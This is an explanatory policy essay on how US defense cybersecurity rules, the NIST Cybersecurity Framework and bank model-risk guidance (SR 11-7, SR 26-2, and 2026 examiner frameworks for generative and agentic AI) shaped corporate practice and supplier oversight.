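The case of MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, shows how the scoring system can produce evidence that a contractor's statement was false. In January 2021 the company posted a score of 104. In July 2022 its consultant told it that the correct score was −142. It didn't correct the posted score until June 2023, after the government had served it with a subpoena, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million. Under the original clause, the government would have had to prove that a vague acceptance of 110 requirements was false, but here it could use a dated score and the consultant's report that contradicted it.

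These settlements generally don't include an admission of liability. They are also few compared with the number of suppliers, and most small companies will never face one. But the law gives the official who signs the yearly affirmation a reason to care whether it is true, because the company's security staff will know if it isn't.

The same mechanism could work for AI if a buyer asked contractors for something equally specific, such as a test result. A false test result can be exposed, but it is much harder to prove that a contractor broke a promise of "responsible AI."

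### Certification arrives, then stops

CMMC was meant to verify companies' cybersecurity through inspections instead of taking their word for it. Its first phase began on November 10, 2025, and required only self-assessments. In the second phase, due on November 10, 2026, many companies that handle defense-related CUI would have needed an outside assessment every three years.

The department had reason to worry about a shortage of assessors. In its 2024 program rule, it estimated that about 76,600 companies would need an outside assessment. By December 2025, the program's accreditation body had authorized 92 assessment organizations. To assess all those companies in three years, each organization would have had to complete more than five assessments a week. GAO found that the department hadn't properly planned for a shortage. Officials pointed out that they could grant waivers, but GAO warned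 that frequent waivers would undermine the purpose of the assessments.

The department's own staff weren't ready either. The program office wanted about 113,000 purchasing employees to take an introductory course within a year of the start. By September 2025, two months before the first phase, 267 had finished it. The rule is enforced through contracts, so it depends on these employees, who decide which level each contract requires and check that the winner has it.

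On July 13, 2026, the department suspended the second phase, so it did not take effect in November. The department, which the administration calls the Department of War, said in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defense work. The third and fourth phases are also suspended, according to Washington Technology's *DOD suspends CMMC Phase 2, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (2026). The law blog Byte Back (2026) reports that officials also told contracting staff to remove the outside certification requirements from new solicitations and, when the opportunity arose, from existing contracts.

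Estimates of the cost vary widely. In 2021, the department estimated that a single assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. Kelly Loeffler, head of the Small Business Administration, said that more than 100,000 small businesses were affected and that compliance could cost nearly $600,000, according to GovConWire. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) gives an estimate of over $7 billion for small businesses.

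The larger figures probably include the cost of the security measures as well as the inspection. If so, much of that money isn't a cost of CMMC, because contractors had been required to have those measures in place since the end of 2017. A company that still faced most of the bill in 2026 had presumably not been complying. This helps explain why inspection met so much more resistance than the original clause, because it would have made companies pay for measures that many of them had accepted only on paper.

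The suspension did not change NIST's text. Contractors that handle CUI must still meet the second revision of SP 800-171 under the older clause, assess themselves, and affirm the result. A company that has been honest about its security therefore has the same obligations as before. The Department of War says it will also conduct some assessments itself.

It is less clear how many companies have been honest, or even accurate. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that self-assessment scores reached a record high in August 2026 while contractors doubted the accuracy of their own scores. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a similar pattern in surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Both firms sell products or services to contractors with compliance problems, so they benefit from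 such findings, but the pattern is close to what the inspector general found in 2019. A contractor that posts a score it doubts is also taking a legal risk. The law firm Jenner & Block warns in the full title of *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* that enforcement risk remains.

Some contractors are still pursuing certification despite the pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey by Redspin, a company in the certification business, in which most respondents were still working toward Level 2 certification or already had it. Companies that answer such a survey are likely to be more committed than others. But a company that has already spent money on certification has reason to finish, and a certificate may still help it win work from a large contractor that wants proof of compliance.

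The department asked for comments on what should happen next and got more than 1,100 responses. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that more than half favored the pause and some reform. Assessors asked how anyone would now prove that suppliers follow federal policy, which Davies said the department still had to resolve. The Cyber AB, the accreditation body, defended its market of private assessors as the opposite of bureaucracy but supported cutting duplicate paperwork.

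Davies also raised a more basic objection, that an assessment records a company's security on one day and that CMMC covered data but not factory machines. An attack that stops a production line could hurt the military as much as the theft of a drawing. By late October, more than three months after the department had promised a 60-day study, the review had produced a list of short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

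The Defense Department has been attaching NIST's text to its contracts for more than a decade. The text was in the contracts within a couple of years and has stayed there, but there is still no reliable checking of whether suppliers follow it. Whether a Pentagon AI clause changes what suppliers do will probably depend on who inspects them and who pays for the inspections.

### The framework nobody had to follow

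NIST's other route to private companies began when Congress failed to pass a cybersecurity bill in 2012. In February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST to write a voluntary framework for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. NIST held public workshops and published the Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014.

The framework sorts security work into five functions: Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. NIST added a sixth, Govern, in 2024. Under each function, it lists outcomes, such as knowing which devices are on the network, and points to existing standards that explain how to achieve them. A company compares the outcomes it achieves now with the ones it wants and works on the gaps. There is no pass or fail, and NIST doesn't issue certificates. The AI RMF later took much the same form.

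People often describe the framework as a great success, and it may well be, but the adoption figures are weak:

- The research firm Gartner estimated that 30 percent of US organizations used it in 2015 and forecast 50 percent by 2020. NIST publicized both numbers. The second is a prediction, and people have sometimes quoted it as a measurement.
- A 2016 survey of 338 technology and security professionals found that 29 percent of their organizations used it, behind the payment card industry's standard at 47 percent. The sponsor, Tenable, sells security software, and respondents could name several frameworks.
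- In a 2018 survey of 239 health care security professionals by HIMSS, a health technology association, about 58 percent said their organizations used NIST's framework. People who answer security surveys probably work at organizations that take security seriously.
- NIST has counted more than two million downloads. One person can download a document several times and never use it.

None of these is a representative sample of American companies, and some of the firms that reported "use" may have adopted only the text. The federal agencies responsible for critical infrastructure haven't measured adoption much better. Congress's auditors reported in 2022 that those agencies had determined the extent of adoption in only three of 16 sectors.

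Nobody has shown that most firms follow NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, so it has not been shown to be a de facto default in the strict sense. The evidence suggests that it became the usual point of reference, and that companies, their lawyers and regulators often use it when they need a shared way to talk about security.

The government did much to spread NIST's cybersecurity framework to private companies. President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it in 2017, though it stayed voluntary outside government. In January 2021 Congress told the health department to consider whether a hospital had followed recognized security practices, including NIST's, when deciding on penalties under the health privacy law. The hospital must show that the practices had been in place for the previous 12 months, so it gets no credit for adopting them after a breach. Some state laws offer a legal defense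 to companies that followed similar practices.

Bank regulators went further and retired their own cybersecurity self-assessment tool for banks in August 2025. They had published it in 2015 with a guide that matched it to NIST's framework. When they retired it, they suggested that banks use other resources, including the latest version of the framework. A regulator that can refer companies to NIST's technical document avoids the expense of keeping its own up to date. This works only while NIST updates its documents, as it has with the Cybersecurity Framework but not with the AI RMF.

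Insurers have had a narrower effect, though perhaps a stronger one. Many ask about the framework, but there is little public evidence that following it lowers a premium. Their application forms focus on particular measures, such as backups and multifactor login. After ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020, many insurers refused to cover companies without multifactor login, or charged them much more. A dentist's office with no defense contract and no interest in NIST could therefore end up installing multifactor login, the same control that a machine shop loses five points for lacking.

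## How did a bank supervisors' letter become the standard way to manage models?

Bank regulators eventually referred banks to NIST for cybersecurity, but they wrote their own guidance on models twelve years before NIST published the AI RMF. On April 4, 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued 21 pages on *model risk management*, the practice of listing, testing, independently checking and monitoring the models an organization relies on. The Federal Reserve issued it as Supervision and Regulation Letter 11-7, so most people call it SR 11-7.

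### What SR 11-7 expected of a bank

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a quantitative method that applies theories, techniques and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates. This definition covers credit scores, forecasts of mortgage losses and many spreadsheets. The inputs can be an expert's opinions, as long as the output is a number. A program that drafts letters to customers doesn't fit the definition well, which became a problem once banks started using chatbots.

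A model can cause losses because it contains a mistake, or because a bank uses a sound model for the wrong job, such as scoring mortgage applicants with a model built for car loans. To catch both problems, SR 11-7 told banks to keep an inventory of every model in use, in development or recently retired. The inventory lists each model's purpose, inputs and outputs, any limits on its use, the people responsible for it, and the dates of past and planned checks.

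The guiding principle was *effective challenge*, meaning criticism from informed, objective people with the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed. A reviewer whose bonus depends on launching the model lacks the incentive to challenge it, and a junior analyst lacks influence if nobody has to answer their objections.

Validation, the formal check, has three parts. Reviewers assess the model's *conceptual soundness*, which means its design, assumptions and data. The bank monitors the model for as long as it is in use. It also compares the model's predictions with what happened, a step the guidance calls *outcomes analysis*.

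Much of this had already appeared in the OCC's *Risk Modeling* (2000), which divided models into the same input, processing and reporting components. It told banks to review a model's logic independently, compare the model with others and test its predictions against actual outcomes. The 2011 letter, which the OCC issued jointly with the Federal Reserve, extended the guidance from validation to the whole life of a model, including who builds it, who approves it and who can stop people from using it.

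### One credit score, step by step

Suppose a bank builds a scorecard for credit card applicants and approves those who score 200 or more. It lists the scorecard in its inventory as a model only for new credit card customers. A validator who had no part in building it then asks why the developers chose each variable. She makes small changes to the inputs to see whether the score jumps and compares the results with a credit bureau's score.

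She finds that the developers used data from only two of the ten states where the bank lends. If her challenge is effective, the bank limits the scorecard to those two states or delays the launch until it has better data. If it isn't, she writes a memo, but the scorecard still launches in all ten states.

Credit scores also raise a legal problem, because a variable can predict repayment very well and still be illegal to use. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) warned that a bank using a separate scorecard for Spanish speakers could face challenges under fair lending law, since language can serve as a proxy for national origin.

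After a scorecard launches, new borrowers often take 18 to 24 months to show whether they are good risks, so at first the bank can only check whether applicants resemble the people in the development data. It can also track overrides, when staff overrule the score. If 2,000 applicants score below a cutoff of 200 and loan officers approve 100 of them anyway, the override rate is 5 percent. If those 100 repay as well as the customers who passed, the scorecard is probably missing something the loan officers can see.

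Two years later, the bank can compare predictions with results. In the OCC's example, the scorecard predicted 60 good accounts for every bad one at a score of 200, but the actual figure was 30, so 3.2 percent of accounts at that score were bad instead of 1.6 percent. If the odds have halved at every score, the model still ranks applicants correctly, and the bank may only need to raise its cutoff.

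How much higher depends on how the score is built. If the odds double with every 20 points, as is common, the odds of a good account are now 30 × 2^((score − 200)/20), which equals 60 at a score of 220. The bank can restore the old odds at the cutoff by raising it to 220, but it will then turn away everyone who scores between 200 and 219.

Raising the cutoff helps much less if high scorers are no longer much safer than low scorers. The model has then lost some of its ability to rank people by risk, and the bank may need a new one. The OCC said a new model could take 12 to 24 months to develop and validate.

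SR 11-7 told banks to review each model at least once a year, although the review could just confirm earlier work. The same principles applied to a scorecard bought from a vendor. In 2000, the OCC had warned banks not to assume that a popular product had passed the "market test", because banks that checked such products often found material errors.

### Why banks followed a letter that wasn't law

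The Federal Reserve said its supervisory letters were not binding. But in SR 11-7 it told all banks to make their policies consistent with the letter, and examiners read those policies. In 2000, the OCC had already said that using unvalidated models to manage risk could be "unsafe and unsound", the term for practices against which regulators can use their formal powers.

In 2012 traders in JPMorgan's London office lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, after a new model had made their positions look about half as risky. The bank later found that the model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two rates when the modeler had meant to divide by their average, which halved the result. In January 2013 the OCC issued an order against the bank, citing inadequate development and implementation of models among other failures. It fined the bank $300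 million that September.

Stress tests gave large banks another reason to manage their models carefully. Each year the banks had to project their losses in a severe recession, and the Federal Reserve could block payments to shareholders if it found the projections poorly made. In March 2014 it rejected Citigroup's capital plan, which included $6.4 billion in share buybacks, partly because of weaknesses in how the bank projected revenue and losses under stress. The Federal Reserve's 2015 guidance on capital planning referred the largest banks to SR 11-7. In 2019 the Federal Reserve gave up the power to reject most banks' plans on such grounds.

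The letter also created work for a profession. A bank with hundreds of models needs people who didn't build them to check them, and those people take their methods with them when they change jobs. When the OCC announced the guidance in 2011, Mark Levonian, one of its senior officials, said model risk "should be treated like other risks". By 2017 he had left the agency and was helping to explain the guidance to bankers in their trade magazine. His career fits the professional pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described, but it is hard to say how much of the letter's influence came from people like him and how much from examiners. Examination findings are confidential, so outsiders can't count how often they concerned models.

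The law firm Hunton's *If It Walks Like a Duck* argued that bank regulators treated guidance as binding even though it hadn't gone through public comment or cost-benefit analysis. The GAO's *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) partly agreed, concluding that SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act and that the Federal Reserve should have sent it to Congress before it took effect. GAO accepted that the letter was nonbinding but found that it had a "substantial impact" on how banks ran their business. Regulators kept using it for more than six years afterward.

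### Who borrowed from it

The FDIC adopted the whole text with only technical changes in *Adoption of Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2017). The agency had already been applying the guidance to its larger banks, according to *Is Your Bank Ready for New Model Risk Guidance?* (Levonian, Kiritz and Ravitz, 2017). Banks with less than $1 billion in assets generally didn't have to follow the guidance unless their use of models was significant, complex or unusually risky.

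The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the companies that buy mortgages from lenders, borrowed from the 2011 guidance earlier. *AB 2013-07* (2013) cites the guidance and takes its definition of a model from it almost word for word. The FHFA went further by also telling the companies to treat important spreadsheets and similar tools as models. It wrote the bulletin for the institutions it supervises, but its Office of Inspector General (FHFA OIG) used it in a 2025 audit to judge how a division of the FHFA managed its own models.

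NIST's online playbook for the AI RMF also borrows from bank regulators. It recommends effective challenge by name and lists the regulators' material on model risk among its references. A hospital or retailer that follows the playbook may be using a bank practice without knowing it.

It is harder to tell whether foreign regulators copied the American guidance. Canada's bank regulator issued Guideline E-23 in 2017 and, like the American regulators, divided a model into input, processing and result components, which suggests borrowing. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, sets out five principles, which cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to limit the remaining risk. These overlap heavily with SR 11-7, but regulators who had watched banks'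 models fail in 2008 could have chosen independent checks without copying anyone.

SS1/23 also has a narrower reach than the American letter had. It applies to firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models, though the Prudential Regulation Authority suggested that vendors and consultants might find it useful.

There is less evidence that American insurers borrowed directly from the letter. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' body, published a model bulletin on AI that includes validation and testing similar to a bank's. But the framework it names for insurers to rely on, if they choose, is NIST's.

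Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac show how hard it can be to trace where a practice came from. In April 2026, Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* set terms for the lenders that sell mortgages to Fannie Mae or service them. From August 6, lenders using AI for this work had to have written policies covering a system's whole life, review them every year and give them a designated owner, according to the law firm Cooley's *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers*. They also had to hold their vendors to the same standards. A bank's model risk team would recognize these requirements, and Fannie Mae had itself been under the FHFA's version of SR 11-7 since 2013.

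Freddie Mac's terms, however, refer to "the mapping, measuring and managing of AI risks", as quoted in National Mortgage News' *Freddie Mac issues updates mandating AI governance*. Those are three of the AI RMF's four functions. So a mortgage lender may find long-standing banking practices listed under NIST's headings.

The evidence that companies adopted the letter is thinnest outside regulated finance. RiskTemplate's *SR 11-7 Just Got Replaced After 15 Years* (2026) calls it the de facto standard for financial technology firms, insurers and asset managers, because it was the most concrete document available. That is plausible, but RiskTemplate sells compliance templates and names no company that adopted the letter. Software vendors' interest in the letter is better documented. MathWorks' *SR 11-7*, for example, explains it to potential customers and lists similar guidance from other countries.

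### What changed on April 17, 2026

The three bank regulators replaced the letter with guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps much of the old vocabulary, including effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but is much less strict.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
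|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions | "Complex" quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories |
| Spreadsheets and fixed rules | Spreadsheets "particularly prone to model risk" | Simple arithmetic excluded, along with fixed rules that have no such theory behind them |
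| Harm in view | Financial loss, poor decisions, damage to the bank's reputation | "Adverse financial consequences" |
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their use of models; the FDIC later set a general $1 billion threshold | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Independence | Validators generally have no role in building or using the model | "Sufficient independence"; rigor matters more than the organization chart |
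| Vendors | Banks should require evidence of design and testing | Sound practice includes understanding the product and its performance |
| Failure to follow the guidance | No statement | No supervisory criticism |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Excluded |

The credit card scorecard is still a model because it is based on statistics, but a fixed rule that rejects anyone with a recent bankruptcy is not. JPMorgan's 2012 model would still count because its error, though in simple arithmetic, was part of a statistical model. The same mistake in an ordinary spreadsheet could fall outside the guidance.

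The asset threshold excludes a far larger share of banks than the definition does of models. Well over 95 percent of American banks fall below the $30 billion threshold, though the banks above it hold most of the industry's assets. A smaller bank may still find the guidance relevant if it has many models or complex ones.

For the banks that remain, the amount of work depends on a model's *materiality*. A model is more material if it affects more of the business, or if the bank uses it for something important, such as meeting a regulatory requirement. A scorecard used to decide $2 billion of lending would clearly be material. A model used to choose which customers get a postcard probably wouldn't be, and the bank might only have to list it and watch for changes in how staff use it.

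Both letters were mainly about harm to the bank rather than to its customers. The 2011 letter included harm to the bank's reputation, while the new one, SR 26-2, covers only financial harm. A scorecard that wrongly rejects creditworthy people is a model risk under the new letter only if the rejections cost the bank money. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, which contained the fair lending advice, although the fair lending laws still apply.

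The sentence on supervisory criticism mostly repeats existing policy, though it looks like the biggest change. The regulators had said in 2018 that they would not punish a bank just for departing from guidance, and they wrote that into formal rules in 2021. A banker can now point to the guidance itself when an examiner objects. The wording varies slightly, however. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" won't lead to criticism, which leaves an examiner slightly more room to object.

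The regulators say in a footnote that they can still act if poor model management breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. But under the OCC and FDIC's November rule on financial harm, an unvalidated scorecard at a profitable bank may no longer count as unsafe or unsound.

Another footnote excludes generative and agentic AI. The exclusion covers chatbots and agents, but not the machine-learning models that many lenders use to score applicants. For the excluded systems, the regulators tell a bank only that its own risk management "should guide" the choice of controls. The word "should" appears throughout SR 11-7, but only in that footnote in SR 26-2.

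### The regulators' reasons and the critics' replies

The regulators attributed the change to their own experience, industry feedback and fifteen years of advances in modeling. They described generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans for a request for information on how banks use AI, including those systems.

Bankers welcomed the new text. RiskTemplate reports that Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, said the old guidance had created "a great deal of regulatory uncertainty" and made it harder for banks to innovate. Banks couldn't get a clear answer on whether a product built on a large language model counted as a model. Some validation teams were reviewing models once a year even though the models updated in real time.

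Those complaints seem fair, but the 2011 text was more flexible than they suggest. It allowed a small bank with a few simple models to do much less than a large one, and it distinguished a yearly review from a full validation. Even so, in 2025 the OCC had to tell community banks that its guidance didn't require them to validate every model each year. Some of the burden apparently came from examiners, consultants and cautious bank staff, who had turned flexible advice into a fixed routine.

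*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion column in American Banker, agrees that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models but objects that the regulators removed it without a replacement. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests its AI agents, and the bank now has to work out the answer itself. The column adds that SR 11-7 gave each model a responsible owner, whereas agents often work in chains, where one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input and it may be unclear who is responsible for the result.

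The exclusion also fits poorly with SR 26-2's own principle that a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity, because the most complex systems a bank uses are outside the guidance's scope. If the bank replaces its scorecard with an agent that reads applications and decides who gets a card, the guidance no longer covers that decision, even though the bank is making the same loans to the same people.

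However, there is a practical case for leaving agents out. A validator can compare a predicted default rate with the actual one, but an agent that handles complaints produces thousands of different conversations and actions, often with no single number to check. If the regulators had applied the old tests to agents, banks might have produced a lot of paperwork and learned little about how their agents behave. This difficulty is a good reason to write different guidance for agents, but a weaker reason to issue none.

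### Will the copies outlive the original?

Britain's SS1/23 never depended on the American letter for its authority, and an updated version was still in the British regulator's rulebook in August 2026. Canada is already broadening its rules while the United States narrows its own. A revised E-23, published in September 2025 and effective May 1, 2027, extends the Canadian guideline to insurers and explicitly covers AI. The consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent.

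That gives a few American operations a reason to keep the stricter practice. Toronto-Dominion and Bank of Montreal both own large banks in the United States, and running one inventory for the whole group may be cheaper than keeping two. By Bradford's reasoning, the Canadian rule would spread to those subsidiaries but not to purely American competitors.

The FHFA copied the definition of a model into its own bulletin, so the OCC couldn't change that definition by withdrawing the source. The bulletin's footnotes now cite a document the OCC has rescinded, but Fannie Mae's duties come from the bulletin.

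Private copies can last because nobody has a strong reason to update them. In June 2026, two months after the replacement, KYE Protocol's *Fed SR 11-7* still advertised that the company's AI control product covered 80 percent of the old letter. MathWorks still had its page up in August. Neither page shows that any customer validates models more carefully as a result.

Large banks will probably keep most of the practices for conventional models, so their vendors will still have reason to prepare test results. These banks already have the staff and software, SR 26-2 still describes a model inventory as common industry practice, and a bank that stopped validating its credit models could lose a lot of money. A bank with $5 billion in assets is more likely to cut back, especially on independent review, because it has few specialists and regulators no longer generally expect it to follow the guidance.

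The replacement may hardly matter outside banking. A retailer that wrote effective challenge into its AI policy never answered to bank examiners, so its managers can keep the practice for as long as they find it useful. They can also stop doing it without removing it from the policy.

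## What do bank examiners now ask about generative and agentic AI?

The April 2026 guidance on models, SR 26-2, left banks to choose their own controls for generative and agentic AI. Examiners still had to inspect banks that used these systems. State supervisors published a guide for their examiners on September 16, and the OCC published one for its own on November 4. Neither guide binds banks, but both give them a good idea of what examiners may ask.

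In April the OCC also announced plans for a formal request for information on how banks use AI, but it doesn't appear to have issued one by early December. It intends to update its examiner framework regularly in response to feedback, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks can therefore still comment, but without the set questions, deadline and public file of replies that a formal request usually brings.

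### The OCC's six pillars

The OCC framework, issued as Bulletin 2026-54, covers AI in ordinary banking work such as lending, payments and customer service. According to a footnote, the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance covers other models. The OCC prepared the text with help from AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

The framework has sixteen components, grouped under six pillars. Two of the components, human control and cybersecurity, each appear under two pillars. Suppose a bank has an agent that answers complaints about fees and can refund up to $50 without asking anyone. An examiner could apply the pillars to it like this:

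| Pillar | Components | A question about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which accounts can it open, and what can it change? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality | Can the bank recover a refund sent to the wrong person? |
| Control | Human control, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | Could a customer's message trick it into paying? |
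| Oversight | Governance, human control, performance monitoring, reporting | Who gets the alert if refunds jump on a Sunday? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | How do staff handle refunds when the agent is off? |
| Assurance | Testing, documentation, vendor risk, internal audit | Which version of the supplier's model did the bank test? |

The framework distinguishes two kinds of human control, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). *Human-in-the-loop* generally means that a person approves an action before it happens. *Human-on-the-loop* means that a person watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in.

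The choice depends partly on volume. If the agent issues 4,000 refunds a day and each takes a minute to approve, the bank needs about 67 hours of staff time a day, which removes much of the reason for having an agent. Having a supervisor watch the running total, with the power to stop the agent, takes far less staff time.

That supervisor has to watch for rare, expensive faults as well as average accuracy. If the agent gets 99.9 percent of its refunds right, the four daily mistakes cost the bank at most $200. A fault that repeats a $50 refund every second would cost $180,000 in an hour. The performance monitoring component covers both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm, and it mentions real-time monitoring.

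Most of the suggestions are worded as options. A bank "may" document what an agent is allowed to do, and its controls "could" become stricter as the stakes rise. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and it doesn't require banks to define a separate *risk appetite* (the amount of risk the board is willing to accept) for AI. But the governance component mentions that a board may establish one, and an examiner might still ask why a bank hasn't.

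### Why a simple agent can be riskier than a clever one

The framework includes a sample method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers. A bank may base its classification on the consequences of a failure, how much authority it has given the system and how closely people oversee it, with less weight on how advanced the technology is.

The OCC concludes that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. If the agent pays the wrong account, the money may be gone before anyone notices, whereas an employee can throw away a bad draft.

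SR 26-2 excludes both systems. For the models it covers, it treats greater complexity as greater inherent risk. The November framework gives examiners a reason to look at the payment agent first.

A bank that follows this method has to classify each use of a model separately. Suppose it lets the drafting model email customers directly. The software hasn't changed, but a mistake now reaches someone outside the bank, so the new use may belong in a higher tier. The bank may also consider whether it can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data is and which other systems depend on the result.

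Human oversight is probably the easiest of these factors to exaggerate. An employee who approves 500 payments an hour has about seven seconds for each one. The bank can truthfully report that a person approves every payment, even if that person hardly reads them. Examiners will miss this if they read only the policy, but they might catch it if they ask how often employees reject a payment.

### What state examiners ask for

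The September guide comes from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the association of state banking agencies. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the guide contains questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use, and that the state agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks. National banks, which the OCC supervises, are fewer but hold most of the industry's assets, and every state-chartered bank with federal deposit insurance also has a federal supervisor.

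The state guide fills two gaps in SR 26-2. It covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). It also suits small banks, which fall below SR 26-2's size threshold.

The guide is also meant for examining state-licensed nonbank financial institutions, according to a CSBS press release carried by Targeted News Service. These include many mortgage lenders and money transfer companies, which federal bank examiners don't normally visit. But CSBS is an association, so each state agency decides how much of the guide to use.

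Examiners may begin by asking where the bank uses AI. If the bank says it uses none, they could still ask for its software and vendor inventories, list of approved tools and records of recent platform changes, as PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026) explains. Staff sometimes use chatbots the bank hasn't approved, and an ordinary software update can add AI the bank didn't request.

For example, a small bank's customer service software might gain an automatic reply feature in an update. Nobody at the bank would think of this as buying AI, so the feature wouldn't be on any list of the bank's AI tools. An examiner who found it in the update records would ask who tested it. The bank would then have a good reason to ask all its suppliers to tell it before they add AI to a product.

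An examination can change how a bank keeps its records even if the examiner finds nothing wrong. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes examinations by teams of up to a dozen people that can take six to twelve weeks and involve repeated requests for information. A bank that expects a request for an AI inventory will find it much easier to keep one up to date than to assemble one during the examination.

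By mid-November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision. They expected banks and nonbanks to document how they use AI, manage its risks and protect consumers, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026). Protecting consumers goes beyond SR 26-2, which covers only financial harm to the bank.

### How the questions reach AI suppliers

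Most banks buy or rent AI. A bank that rents an AI agent from a software company to handle refunds remains responsible for what the agent does. In June 2023 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC issued joint guidance on *third-party risk*, the risk a bank takes on when another company does work for it. The guidance isn't law, but it describes what a bank should consider from planning through the end of the contract. Banks should take more care with more critical services.

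During *due diligence*, before signing a contract, the bank looks into the supplier's finances, security and experience. For an AI agent, it would also want test results and an explanation of what data the supplier keeps. Some of the answers may have to come from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, because the supplier may itself rent its model. The bank has no contract with that developer, so it can only press the supplier to ask.

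*Audit rights* let the bank, or an auditor it accepts, check the supplier's controls. Suppliers often offer all their customers the same independent report because they don't want hundreds of banks inspecting their offices. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 also lets regulators examine a company that performs certain services for a bank as if the bank did the work itself. Regulators have long used the law to examine companies that process banks' accounts, but there is no public sign that they have used it on an AI developer.

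*Incident notice* is partly a legal duty. Since 2022, a federal rule has required companies that perform services covered by the 1962 law to tell their bank customers as soon as possible about a computer-security incident that disrupts those services, or is likely to, for four hours or more. A long outage at an AI supplier could qualify. The rule does not clearly cover a model update that leaves the agent running normally but makes it refund the wrong people, so the bank would need a contract term to be sure of hearing about one.

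An *exit plan* sets out how the bank would carry on without the supplier. With ordinary software, that mostly means getting the data back and moving it, but with an AI agent the bank also has to test the replacement, because a different model may respond differently to the same instructions. The same problem arises on a smaller scale whenever a developer retires a version of its model.

A community bank can't dictate terms to a large AI developer, and the 2023 guidance recognizes that some banks have limited bargaining power. Large suppliers tend to write one set of terms for the whole industry. Microsoft, for example, has for years offered banks an amendment to its cloud contracts that lets bank regulators examine the service, including on site. This suggests that bank supervision can change a technology company's standard contracts, but it also shows that the company can limit the change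 to financial customers, as Bradford's point about divisibility would predict.

There is less published evidence on AI contracts. Banks rarely disclose their contracts, and none that cites the November framework appears to be public. Fannie Mae's terms are the clearest example of a financial company passing such duties along. They require mortgage lenders to hold their vendors to the same AI standards, but they predate both examiner guides.

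Suppliers can also buy ready-made answers. RiskTemplate's *AI Risk & Governance* advertises a completed vendor questionnaire for OpenAI and eight stock replies to the questions banks most often ask their partners about AI. RiskTemplate sells these documents, so its page is weak evidence of what banks ask. If the stock replies sell, though, some suppliers will answer a bank's questions without changing anything about their AI.

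### Flexibility and its critics

Banks have a reasonable case for some flexibility. Their complaints about the old model guidance were partly fair, and a detailed federal rule on agents could be out of date within a year.

Banks must manage AI risk even where regulators give them discretion. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that regulators see definitive guidance as impractical while the technology changes so fast, but argues that banks must still confront the dangers. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in September in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have usable tools even without new rules. The OCC framework that followed takes much the same approach by adding AI to existing kinds of risk.

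A group of state attorneys general wants more federal action, and warned Congress in September that AI threatens the financial system. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their position with that of the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. The OCC has since brought agents back into its examiners' reviews, so an examiner can ask a bank to explain an agent that harms customers. That probably hasn't satisfied the attorneys general, because the OCC hasn't created any duty for banks. A statute could let the attorneys general sue over such harm.

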